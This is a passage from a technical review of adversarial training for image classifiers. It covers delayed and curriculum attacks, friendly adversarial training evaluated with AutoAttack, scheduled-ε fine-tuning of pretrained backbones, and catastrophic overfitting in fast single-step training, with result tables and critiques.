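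The group measured robust accuracy with twenty-step PGD, at ε = 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 2/255 on ImageNet:

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial throughout | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| | Clean, then ten attacked epochs | 88.2 | 51.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial throughout | 62 | 20.5 |
| | Clean, then ten attacked epochs | 68.2 | 23.3 |
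| ImageNet | Adversarial throughout | 68.0 | 45.0 |
| | Clean, then ten attacked epochs | 69.5 | 43.0 |

The CIFAR-10 comparison makes the method look better than it should, because the baseline is a deeper Wide ResNet trained without early stopping. With early stopping, Rice's group reached 57.7% accuracy on a similar network under a twenty-step attack, six points more than the fine-tuned network. On ImageNet, fine-tuning lost two points of robust accuracy.

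Jeddi and colleagues report that their method is eight to ten times faster than ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, they list 486 minutes for their method and 5,418 for ordinary adversarial training. They also list about 750 minutes for clean training of the same architecture on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images at the same size, so the 486 minutes seem to leave out the clean training phase. Including it would reduce the speed-up to a little over four times, although anyone who already has a cleanly trained network would get the full speed-up.

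These results seem to contradict Gupta's group, who concluded that adversarial training cannot start from a fully converged clean network. The learning rate probably explains the difference. In Gupta's late switches, the rate had already dropped to a tenth of its initial value or less, so the network could adapt to the attack only in small steps. Jeddi's schedule raises the rate again after the switch, although Jeddi's group also used a different optimiser. Switching late and then restoring the original rate would test this explanation.

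Jeddi's group also fine-tuned one ResNet-18 trained on clean images with six schedules that halved the learning rate at different intervals. Longer intervals raised robust accuracy on the training images but lowered both clean and robust accuracy on the test images. A short adversarial phase may therefore work partly because it ends before the network memorises the attacked images.

### Adding attack steps as training proceeds

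A curriculum makes the attack harder in stages instead of switching it on all at once. Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, used the number of PGD steps as the measure of difficulty:

1. The first lesson uses clean images.
2. After each epoch, the group measures accuracy on validation images under every attack used so far.
3. When that accuracy has not improved for ten epochs, training returns to the best weights and the attack gains one step.
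4. On CIFAR-10, the last lesson uses seven steps.

A k-step attack here moves each pixel value by ε/k per step, so even the one-step attack can change a pixel value by the full ε. The early attacks are weaker only because they search less precisely.

The group found that networks lost robustness to weaker attacks as they trained on stronger ones. On SVHN, accuracy under six-step PGD was nearly 100% after training on seven-step attacks but below 10% after training on nine-step attacks. They therefore filled each batch with equal shares of images from all the attacks used so far. They also rounded the pixel values of test images to 16 levels before classification. With both additions, a ResNet-50 reached 65.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.4% for ordinary adversarial training, counting an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack in a long list.

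The separate effects of the three parts give a very different picture:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Without rounding (%) | With rounding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| Curriculum | 41.1 | 62.8 |
| Mixed batches | 38.7 | 39.9 |
| Curriculum and mixed batches | 2.9 | 65.9 |

Without rounding, the curriculum lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. The network trained with both the curriculum and mixed batches classified 73.4% of images correctly under attacks of up to seven steps but only 2.9% under the full list of attacks, so it resisted little beyond the attacks it had trained on. Cai's attack starts from the clean image, with no random perturbation, which may make its patterns easier to learn.

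The jump from 2.9% to 65.9% is more likely to come from weakened attacks than from a more robust network. Rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, so it can hide the gradients that PGD needs, and Cai and colleagues acknowledged that others had easily broken it when it was used alone. An attacker can also still change the rounded input. Each of the 16 levels is about 16/255 wide, so a change of 8/255 can push almost any pixel value into a neighbouring level, which shifts the value the network receives by a full level.

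### A convergence criterion for attack strength

The number of steps is an imperfect measure of strength, because the same number can bring one image close to its worst perturbation and leave another far from it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measured directly how much room for improvement an attack has left. For a clean image x, an attacked version x′ and the gradient g of the loss at x′, their criterion is:

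c(x′) = ε·‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and the second term is the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient. The criterion estimates how much more the loss could rise if every pixel value moved to whichever end of its permitted range increases the loss. Suppose ε is 8 levels and a pixel's gradient is positive. If the attack has raised the pixel's value by 8, the pixel adds nothing to c. If it has raised the value by 3, the pixel adds 5 times its gradient, and if it has lowered the value by 8, the pixel adds 16 times its gradient. A criterion of zero means that, to a first approximation, the attack cannot raise the loss any further.

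On CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy fell steadily as c approached zero, so the criterion tracks attack strength. However, c is also zero when the gradient vanishes, so a failed attack on a network that masks its gradients would look like the strongest possible attack.

When Wang's group applied the criterion, c, to ordinary adversarial training, they found lower values at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. They interpreted this as the network overfitting to strong attacks early on. A simpler explanation is that an untrained network has small gradients, which make c small regardless of the attack. The group's next experiment provides better evidence. They replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, and the final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout.

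Their full method, dynamic adversarial training, sets a target for c that falls during training. At epoch t the target is

c_t = max(0.5 − 0.5·t/100, 0)

so it is 0.5 at the start, 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero from epoch 100. PGD checks c after every step and stops work on an image once c is at or below the target. Attacks are therefore short and imprecise at first, and use up to the full ten steps in the last 20 epochs. Later papers also abbreviate this method to DAT, so a result under that name may refer to either Wang's method or Gupta's.

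The group's theory supports using precise attacks late in training. The group proved a bound on the size of the training gradient that includes a term proportional to the largest remaining c, and further training does not reduce that term. The proof assumes that the loss around each training image has a single smooth peak, which may not hold for real networks.

On a small eight-layer network, dynamic training raised clean accuracy from 66.3% to 72.2% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 40.0% to 42.4%. Cai's curriculum raised clean accuracy by about as much, but its PGD accuracy reached only 40.1%. Weak early attacks may improve clean accuracy more easily than robustness.

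### Stopping the attack after misclassification

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, dropped the fixed timetable and let the network's own errors determine the attack's length. (This is a different group from the one behind TRADES.) PGD normally goes on raising the loss after the network has already given a wrong answer. In their method, friendly adversarial training, the attack stops soon afterwards:

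1. Start PGD and check the network's answer before each step.
2. While the answer is right, continue, up to ten steps.
3. Once the answer is wrong, take τ more steps and stop.

With τ = 1, an image that the network misclassifies after three steps gets only one more. With τ = 0, an image that the network misclassifies without any attack stays unaltered. An image that the network keeps classifying correctly gets all ten steps.

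The argument for stopping the attack early is that a full attack can push images of one category deep into the region of another. The network then has to give different answers to images that produce similar outputs in its inner layers, which can make training fail. Zhang and colleagues plotted one inner layer's outputs for two categories. The two sets of outputs overlapped heavily after twenty-step PGD but much less after the shortened attack.

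The method produces a curriculum automatically. Early in training, one or two attack steps are enough to make the network misclassify an image. As the network becomes more robust, the average number of steps increases, with a small jump at each drop in the learning rate. This matches the jumps in robust accuracy at the same points in ordinary training. The group also raised τ from 0 to 1 at epoch 50 and to 2 at epoch 90.

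Shortened attacks also allowed training at larger ε. Ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 failed above an ε of about 15/255, while friendly training kept its PGD accuracy at larger values, as perturbation warm-up can. Friendly training's accuracy under C&W fell at the largest values. C&W here means PGD that uses the gap between the highest wrong-class score and the right-class score as its loss.

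Zhang's group compared the curricula on a Wide ResNet, taking the first three rows from Wang and colleagues:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | C&W accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Cai's curriculum | 77.4 | 46.1 | 42.3 |
| Dynamic | 85.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 |
| Friendly, ε = 8/255 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 46.8 |
| Friendly, ε = 16/255 | 87.0 | 49.9 | 48.7 |

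At the same ε, friendly training raised clean accuracy by 2.0 points and hardly changed robust accuracy. The last row shows a larger gain, but that network was trained with twice the ε, so the result does not isolate the effect of stopping the attack. All the gains over the ordinary network are much smaller than the one Rice's group later got by stopping training early.

### What AutoAttack reveals about shortened attacks

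The main objection to friendly training comes from Pang and colleagues, who tested its stopping rule in their standard set-up. They raised τ by one at two chosen epochs and measured accuracy with both ten-step PGD and AutoAttack:

| Network | Epochs at which τ rises | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Full attack throughout | 82.5 | 53.6 | 48.5 |
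| | 40 and 70 | 86.5 | 52.7 | 46.6 |
| | 40 and 100 | 86.6 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| | 60 and 100 | 85.7 | 52.9 | 46.0 |
| Wide ResNet | Full attack throughout | 86.1 | 56.6 | 52.2 |
| | 40 and 70 | 88.3 | 56.1 | 50.2 |
| | 40 and 100 | 88.3 | 55.5 | 49.4 |
| | 60 and 100 | 88.8 | 56.4 | 49.8 |

On the ResNet-18, the rule raised clean accuracy from 82.5% to about 86% and lowered PGD accuracy by less than a point, but AutoAttack accuracy fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points. PGD overestimated robustness by 5.1 points for the ordinary network and by 6.1 to 7.2 points for the others. The Wide ResNet shows the same pattern, so PGD misses much of the robustness lost when the rule raises clean accuracy.

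Friendly training gains four points in clean accuracy and loses about two in robust accuracy. This trade-off may be worthwhile for some uses, but Zhang and colleagues had argued that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy. To show that their rule is at least a good way to make the trade, they would need to compare it with other methods, such as TRADES with a smaller weight on robustness, at equal clean accuracy.

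The method's leaderboard result is a better defence of it, since the released model was good for its time, but the result does not show that the shortened attack was the reason. Pang's group list Zhang's released Wide ResNet at 84.5% clean accuracy and 53.5% under AutoAttack, marginally above the 53.4% of Rice's wider network. This model appears, from its clean accuracy, to be the version that combines friendly training with TRADES at a training ε of 16/255. When Pang's group retrained ordinary TRADES on the same architecture with stronger weight decay, they got 85.5% clean accuracy and 53.9% under AutoAttack.

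Pang's result may not apply to dynamic training, which shortens the attack mainly at the start and finishes with 20 epochs at full strength. Friendly training still shortens the attack on easily fooled images in the last epoch. Delayed training, like dynamic training, ends with full attacks, so it should avoid this weakness.

### Choosing the perturbation for each image

Friendly training uses weaker attacks on the images that are easiest to attack, and researchers disagree about whether that is wise. Some methods give more weight to images near the decision boundary because they are the most vulnerable, while others, including Ding's margin-based method, weaken the attack on those images.

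Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with weaker attacks on some of the images. They defined a boundary image as one that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual ε. They trained on images that the network already misclassified without attacking them. Reducing the perturbation of boundary images to 0.8/255 or zero barely changed robust accuracy, and it could improve clean accuracy if the perturbation was well chosen. The network lost much of its robustness when they did the same to the other correctly classified images.

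In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in single-step training. They ranked the 128 images in each batch by the network's confidence in the right answer, divided them into 32 groups of four, and changed ε for one group at a time. Cutting ε from 8/255 to 4/255 for the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points, PGD accuracy by 0.47 and C&W accuracy by 0.41. The network already misclassified most of the images in that group. Raising ε for the most confident groups slightly improved robustness but sometimes lowered clean accuracy.

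They also divided each batch into four groups by the model's confidence and doubled ε to 16/255 for one group. This caused catastrophic overfitting when the group contained the images the model was least confident about, but not when it contained those it was most confident about.

Zhao and colleagues built a method on these results. In a batch of 128, roughly the eight least confident images get an ε near 4/255, the eight most confident get one near 12/255, and the rest stay at 8/255. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 60.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD at its best checkpoint and 59.7% at the end of training. The method also changes the training labels and adds a penalty to the loss, so the choice of ε accounts for only part of the result. The PGD figures may also overstate the model's robustness.

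Both 2026 experiments suggest that a network doesn't need strong attacks on its most difficult images. Friendly training also weakens the attack on difficult images, but it loses robustness under AutoAttack, possibly because it affects more images. The 2026 experiments weakened the attack only on images that the network misclassified or was very close to misclassifying. Friendly training shortens the attack on every image that PGD can fool within the full 8/255, which is about half of the training set for much of an ordinary run. Many of those images are well over 0.8/255 from the boundary, where Wang's 2026 experiment found that full-strength attacks are essential.

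## Adversarial fine-tuning of pretrained models

Many practitioners start with a network already trained on a large image collection and fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on their own task. They keep the pretrained layers, called the backbone, and replace the last layer with a new "head", which has random weights and one output per new category. Ordinary fine-tuning raises accuracy from the first epoch, because the backbone already computes useful features and the head only has to learn which categories they indicate. In adversarial fine-tuning, which trains on attacked images, even clean accuracy can stay near chance for half of training.

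### Useful features that an attack can reverse

Adversarial training from random weights stalls at large ε because the network has not yet learned any useful features. A backbone from standard pretraining has many useful features, but most are non-robust, so the attack can shift them toward a wrong answer before the head has learned to use them.

Fine-tuning on clean images from a new task can reduce robustness. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer on clean images from Caltech256, a set of everyday objects in 257 categories. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 updates. Robust accuracy at ε = 1/255 rose to about 25% by around update 400, then fell to about 10%. Li's group concludes that the network came to rely on non-robust features of the new images.

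Adversarial fine-tuning must counteract this tendency. *AutoLoRA* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2024) found that the clean and adversarial losses update the backbone's weights in strongly divergent directions.

### Delayed learning at a fixed ε

In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues measured how long the conflict delays learning. They fine-tuned whole networks for 50 epochs on five small datasets: Caltech256, Stanford Cars, FGVC-Aircraft, Stanford Dogs and CUB (bird species). The last four are harder because their categories look alike. The attack was APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, with seven steps in training and ten in testing.

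The group defined the delay as the time until clean validation accuracy first exceeds 5%. Random guessing would score 1% on Aircraft and about 0.5% on Caltech and Cars. At a fixed ε of 4/255, learning began around epoch 10 on Caltech, around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Larger perturbations lengthened the delay, and in some runs accuracy never passed 5%.

The delay had a correlation of more than 90% with the final loss of accuracy. Part of that correlation is automatic, since a run that never passes 5% has both the longest delay and almost the lowest possible accuracy. The learning rate may matter too. It followed a cosine schedule and had fallen to roughly a third of its peak by epoch 30, so a network that started late trained at a low rate. Longer training at a high rate would show whether the delay does lasting harm or only uses up the available epochs.

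In tests of two transformer backbones, ViT and Swin, adversarial fine-tuning with even a small ε of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. At 4/255, the drop was at least 10 points on every dataset.

### Learning the task before the attack

The group's remedy is to let the network learn the task first. For epoch t and a target perturbation size ε_g, their schedule is:

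- ε(t) = 0 for t < 12
- ε(t) = ε_g · (t − 12)/25 for 12 ≤ t < 37
- ε(t) = ε_g for t ≥ 37

When the target ε is 8/255, ε is 3.2/255 at epoch 22 and 6.4/255 at epoch 32. The group based both switch points on Swin on Aircraft, their most severe failure. Ordinary fine-tuning had reached 90% of its final validation accuracy there by epoch 11, and the delay at fixed ε averaged about 37 epochs.

They tested the schedule on six backbones. ViT, Swin, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt had learned from labelled ImageNet photographs. The other two, a ViT and a ConvNeXt, came from CLIP, a method that trains a network to match images with their captions. The table gives averages over all six at the end of training:

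| Dataset | Target ε | Clean accuracy, fixed → scheduled (%) | Robust accuracy, fixed → scheduled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 4/255 | 65.4 → 81.0 | 43.0 → 48.9 |
| | 8/255 | 50.4 → 75.5 | 25.7 → 33.6 |
| CUB | 4/255 | 47.2 → 77.4 | 23.6 → 34.6 |
| | 8/255 | 19.5 → 70.2 | 5.3 → 17.4 |
| Dogs | 4/255 | 46.0 → 70.8 | 18.8 → 21.5 |
| | 8/255 | 20.0 → 59.0 | 5.7 → 8.6 |
| Cars | 4/255 | 25.7 → 82.4 | 14.2 → 45.3 |
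| | 8/255 | 4.7 → 77.3 | 2.5 → 28.5 |
| Aircraft | 4/255 | 6.4 → 69.2 | 3.5 → 29.8 |
| | 8/255 | 2.6 → 64.8 | 1.8 → 20.5 |

The schedule helped most where fixed ε had failed. For Swin on Aircraft at 4/255, clean accuracy rose from 7.7% to 73.8% and robust accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. Boundary error grew from 2.9 to 41.8 points, but it was small under fixed ε only because the network had learned almost nothing.

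The schedule sometimes reduced robust accuracy where fixed ε already worked. On Dogs at 4/255, Swin's robust accuracy fell from 26.9% to 24.3%, and the other three ImageNet backbones lost between 3.9 and 5.3 points. The average for Dogs rose only because the two CLIP backbones, which had done very badly at fixed ε, improved enough to offset these losses. Across all datasets, robust accuracy fell in 9 of 30 comparisons at 4/255 and in 3 of 30 at 8/255, always with an ImageNet backbone, while clean accuracy rose in all 60 comparisons.

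During the clean phase, validation accuracy climbed as in ordinary fine-tuning. Robust accuracy rose once ε began to increase, while clean accuracy stayed high. In the loss curves for Swin on Cars, the scheduled run had about the same adversarial loss as the fixed run by epoch 37 but a much lower clean loss. The group infers that the two methods lead to different local minima.

The fixed-ε baseline may be weaker than it needs to be, even though the group tuned the learning rate and weight decay for fixed ε and reused them for the schedule. The group chose settings by clean accuracy and allowed 30 minutes per configuration, while one full run took between 15 minutes and an hour. They probably judged many settings on short runs, in which a delayed network would not yet have started to learn.

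Weak evaluation attacks are a smaller concern. For Swin on Cars and Aircraft, AutoAttack lowered the scheduled networks' robust accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The paper does not report this check for Dogs, where the two methods' results are closer.

### Expected robustness

Ngnawé's group also introduced a measure under which the schedule wins all 60 comparisons. Expected robustness is the average accuracy over all perturbation sizes from zero to the target:

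expected robustness = (1/ε_g) · ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_g

Acc(ε) is the accuracy under attacks of size ε. The group measured it in steps of 1/255 and joined the points with straight lines. For a target of 4/255, the average accuracy along this curve is (½A₀ + A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + ½A₄)/4, where Aᵢ is the accuracy at i/255.

If accuracy falls in a straight line as ε grows, expected robustness equals the mean of clean and robust accuracy. The measured values are close to this mean. Swin's scheduled run on Dogs had 72.7% clean and 24.3% robust accuracy, which average 48.5%, and its expected robustness was also 48.5%. In practice, a point of clean accuracy therefore raises expected robustness about as much as a point of robust accuracy.

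Clean and robust accuracy both rose with every backbone on Aircraft and Cars, so the choice of measure does not change the verdict there. It matters when one accuracy rose and the other fell. On Dogs, Swin gained 10.8 points of clean accuracy and lost 2.6 points of robust accuracy, so fixed ε is better only if robust accuracy gets more than about 81% of the weight. For ResNet-50 on Caltech, which gained 9.1 points of clean accuracy and lost 5.3 points of robust accuracy, the threshold is about 63%.

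The group defends the measure as more realistic, since an input may or may not have been altered. A uniform average suits perturbations of unpredictable size. But an attacker who can change each pixel by 4/255 has little reason to stop at 1/255, so robust accuracy at the full ε is the relevant figure for such an attacker. The group notes that other weightings are possible, including one that puts all the weight on the target.

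### How fast to raise ε

The two switch points matter a great deal. The group varied them for Swin on Cars:

| ε starts to rise (epoch) | ε reaches target (epoch) | Clean / robust at 4/255 (%) | Clean / robust at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed) | 60.2 / 31.9 | 6.5 / 3.2 |
| 0 | 30 | 78.4 / 44.7 | 63.3 / 21.8 |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3 / 40.3 | 75.4 / 19.9 |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1 / 48.6 | 74.8 / 26.0 |
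| 12 | 12 | 1.9 / 1.4 | 1.3 / 1.3 |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0 / 47.3 | 78.1 / 26.6 |
| 12 | 37 (standard) | 84.7 / 43.2 | 78.0 / 23.5 |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8 / 35.8 | 81.1 / 16.6 |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3 / 24.8 | 81.0 / 12.1 |

(In the group's main results, the fixed run at 8/255 has 13.2% clean and 5.6% robust accuracy, so small differences in this table may be noise.)

Switching from clean images to the full attack at epoch 12 destroyed what the network had learned, and the network never recovered. Gupta's group had made the same kind of switch successfully on CIFAR-10, so the damage must depend on the task, the network or the training settings. Raising the attack strength gradually from the first epoch, with no clean phase, restored much of the lost accuracy.

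Reaching the target at epoch 30 instead of epoch 37 raised robust accuracy at 4/255 by 4.1 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points. At 8/255, it raised robust accuracy by 3.1 points without lowering clean accuracy. Robustness probably improved because the network trains on the full attack for more epochs. The standard schedule is therefore not the best one for Cars, and other switch points might also recover the robustness lost on Dogs.

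The order of the perturbation sizes matters as well as their average. The group tried drawing ε at random between zero and the target in each epoch, which averages half the target, as the standard schedule does over its 50 epochs. For Swin on Aircraft at 4/255, random ε gave 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy, compared with 73.8% and 32.0% for the schedule.

An automatic version starts raising ε when validation accuracy levels off, and ε reaches its target only at the end of training. This version matched the standard schedule's clean accuracy but was less robust. For ConvNeXt on Cars at 4/255, its robust accuracy was 50.3%, compared with 57.7% for the standard schedule.

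### Robust and non-robust pretraining

Some researchers avoid the problem by starting from an adversarially pretrained backbone. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* that this is necessary, at least for methods that update only a small part of the network. Starting from ordinary ImageNet weights, none of these methods reached 20% robust accuracy on Caltech at ε = 8/255. Training only the head gave less than 5%, which is unsurprising because the head cannot change the features it receives. CLIP weights were no better, despite CLIP's much larger training set.

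All of Hua's runs used a fixed ε, which explains part of the failure. When Ngnawé's group fine-tuned the whole CLIP transformer on Caltech at 8/255, the ε schedule raised robust accuracy from 7.3% to 33.7%. They did not test the schedule on methods that update only part of the network.

A robust start still has a clear advantage for most tasks. Ngnawé's group compared ordinary and robust ConvNeXt backbones at 4/255:

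| Dataset | Backbone | Fixed ε, clean / robust (%) | Scheduled ε, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Ordinary | 83.3 / 61.5 | 89.4 / 61.5 |
| | Robust | 85.2 / 67.1 | 87.9 / 66.9 |
| Cars | Ordinary | 69.6 / 43.2 | 88.9 / 57.7 |
| | Robust | 86.1 / 68.4 | 88.4 / 63.9 |
| Aircraft | Ordinary | 7.6 / 4.5 | 78.4 / 38.0 |
| | Robust | 78.3 / 62.0 | 80.2 / 49.7 |

On Aircraft, the ordinary backbone matched the robust one's clean accuracy with the schedule, but its robust accuracy was still 24 points lower. Robust backbones hardly need the schedule. On Aircraft, it lowered the robust ConvNeXt's robust accuracy by 12.3 points and raised its clean accuracy by 1.9 points. Ngnawé and colleagues report that expected robustness improved overall for robust backbones, but this network's fell from 62.2% to 57.1% on Aircraft at 8/255.

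Robust pretraining is not always necessary. With the schedule, the CLIP ConvNeXt reached 90.9% clean and 74.1% robust accuracy on Cars at 4/255, both higher than the robust ConvNeXt achieved with or without the schedule.

The initialization of the head also matters. Hua and colleagues started from a robust Swin backbone, trained only the head on attacked images, and then fine-tuned the whole network. Averaged over five datasets, this gave 84.0% clean and 46.3% robust accuracy, compared with 76.3% and 40.0% when fine-tuning started from a random head. On Dogs, training the head alone gave 45.5% robust accuracy, and fine-tuning the whole network afterward added only 0.1 points. Fine-tuning everything from a random head gave 24.8%, so on that dataset it mainly destroyed robustness that the backbone already had.

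In the largest comparison, whether robust or ordinary pretraining worked better depended on the length of training. Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, fine-tuned 40 backbones on six small datasets at a fixed ε of 4/255. They ranked the results by accuracy on clean images, under three kinds of attack and under common corruptions such as blur. Robust backbones took the top three places when training lasted five epochs or updated only the head. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a ConvNeXt with ordinary pretraining came first, and the best robust backbone came ninth out of 80 combinations of backbone and loss. Five epochs would be too few for most of the delayed networks in Ngnawé's experiments to start learning, which may explain the difference. Only five of the 40 backbones were robust, so the others had many more chances to reach the top,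 and the ninth place is weaker evidence about the average robust backbone.

The winning ConvNeXt was trained with TRADES, as were almost all the leading combinations. The clean-image term in TRADES could shorten the delay even without a schedule, though Heuillet's group did not measure delays. They also report that robust backbones did better when fine-tuning used a different loss from pretraining. All five robust backbones had been pretrained with plain adversarial training, so the different loss was always TRADES, and the benefit may come from TRADES itself rather than from the switch.

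### Clean starts on ImageNet

Starting from a network trained on clean images can also help when the task stays the same. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, adversarially trained networks on ImageNet at a fixed ε of 4/255 for 50 epochs, starting from either random weights or a network already trained on clean ImageNet images. ConvStem is a modified first stage that uses several small convolutions instead of the usual division of the image into patches. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack.

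| Network | Random start, clean / robust (%) | Clean start, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0 / 37.1 | 69.4 / 41.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 64.2 / 37.6 | 69.1 / 42.2 |
| ViT-S | 61.5 / 31.8 | 66.8 / 39.1 |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 62.8 / 34.4 | 71.2 / 44.3 |

Clean and robust accuracy both rose by 4.5 to 9.9 points. The networks with a clean start had more training in total, so the comparison does not show that clean epochs are a better use of the same computation. But anyone who can download a trained network can get the gain with almost no extra computation. Starting from networks that had also trained on the larger ImageNet-21k did not improve robustness further.

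Singh and colleagues attribute the gain to the low clean loss at the start, which helps early in adversarial training. Their networks did not need a gradual rise in ε, unlike many of Ngnawé's. This is probably because the head was already trained on the categories and ImageNet supplies far more images, and so more updates per epoch. The learning rate also rose gradually over the first ten epochs.

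The clean start also made strong data augmentation possible. ConvNeXt failed to train with it from random weights, as Debenedetti's group had also found. From a clean start, the augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5%. It made little difference to ViT-S, which needed longer training to benefit.

Singh's group started from networks already robust at 4/255 and trained them for 25 more epochs at 8/255. Their largest ConvNeXt reached 33.2% robust accuracy, compared with 28.7% for a large XCiT that Debenedetti's group had trained from scratch at 8/255. The ConvNeXt was already almost seven points ahead at 4/255, so its lead at 8/255 is no evidence that the two-stage method is better.

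### Preserving what the backbone knows

CLIP can classify images without a new head by comparing an image's embedding (the list of numbers the network computes from it) with the embeddings of category names. Its clean accuracy therefore starts high, and adversarial fine-tuning can only preserve or damage it. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) tracked this accuracy while training CLIP to keep each attacked image's embedding close to the original network's embedding of the clean image. Clean accuracy dropped and was unstable early in training, especially at ε = 8/255 and 10/255.

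Instead of weakening the early attack, they limited how far the embedding of a clean image may move:

‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ · ‖φ₀(x)‖²

Here φ is the network in training, φ₀ is the original network and ρ is the tolerance. With ρ = 0.1, an embedding may move by up to about 32% of its original length. A small second network sets a penalty for each image and raises it when the image's embedding moves beyond this limit. With this method, clean accuracy stayed stable even at 10/255. A larger ρ increased robustness but reduced clean accuracy. At equal clean accuracy, the method was more robust than a penalty with a fixed weight.

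Keeping the original training task may also help. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on attacked web images and their captions, much as in its pretraining. This clearly outperformed the standard method of fine-tuning on labelled categories. Average robust accuracy was 35.6%, or 38.4% with added penalties, against attacks of only ε = 1/255.

High accuracy on the fine-tuning task can hide damage to the backbone. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) covers networks that turn an image into a sequence of codes for other models to use. Adversarial fine-tuning with labels from Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, gave the best clean and robust accuracy on Imagenette. But when the same tokenizer was used with a different model on other tasks, clean performance fell severely. Fine-tuning without labels avoided this drop, even at twice the ε.

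## Collapse of robust accuracy in single-step training

In multi-step adversarial training, robust accuracy can fall by several points late in the run, but on CIFAR-10 it stays far above zero. Single-step training is faster, but its robust accuracy can collapse. Clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD rise together at first. Then PGD accuracy drops to almost zero within about an epoch, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or even jumps. After this collapse, known as catastrophic overfitting, boundary error is nearly as large as clean accuracy.

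### The collapse up close

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan studied a similar run in finer detail and found that the fall took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, PGD accuracy went from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

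Clean accuracy probably rises because the training attack no longer fools the network, which is then in effect training on clean images. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example at ε = 16/255. At its best checkpoint, a ResNet-18 had 54.7% clean accuracy and 26.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD. At the end of training, it had 80.8% clean accuracy, 76.6% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

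Clean accuracy can also collapse. In *SORA*, plain FGSM training on 100 ImageNet categories produced a network with 16.0% clean accuracy and 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Fast training with a random start

Researchers had largely dismissed single-step training until Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made it work with a small change. Their version of FGSM starts from a random perturbation within ε, as PGD does, instead of from the clean image, and clips the total change to ε after its single step. They also used a cyclic learning rate and half-precision arithmetic, which speeds up each calculation.

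The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255. The single-step runs lasted 30 epochs and the PGD run 40, except where training stopped early. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1 | 38.9 | 7.9 |
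| One step of 8/255 from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.0 | 42.4 | 12.2 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3 | 44.0 | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| The same, stopped early | 70.9 | 40.4 | 8.8 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5 | 50.7 | 68.8 |

With a random start and a step of 10/255, single-step training came within five points of PGD training in less than a fifth of the time. A separate test measured how few epochs each method needed to reach 45% robust accuracy. Single-step training took 15 epochs and just over six minutes, while PGD training took ten epochs but over 17 minutes.

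The single step accounts for only part of the speed-up. Mądry's original PGD training took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. The PGD run in the table was already about 70 times faster because it used a shorter schedule, half precision and a different network. Replacing PGD with a single step made training another five to six times faster.

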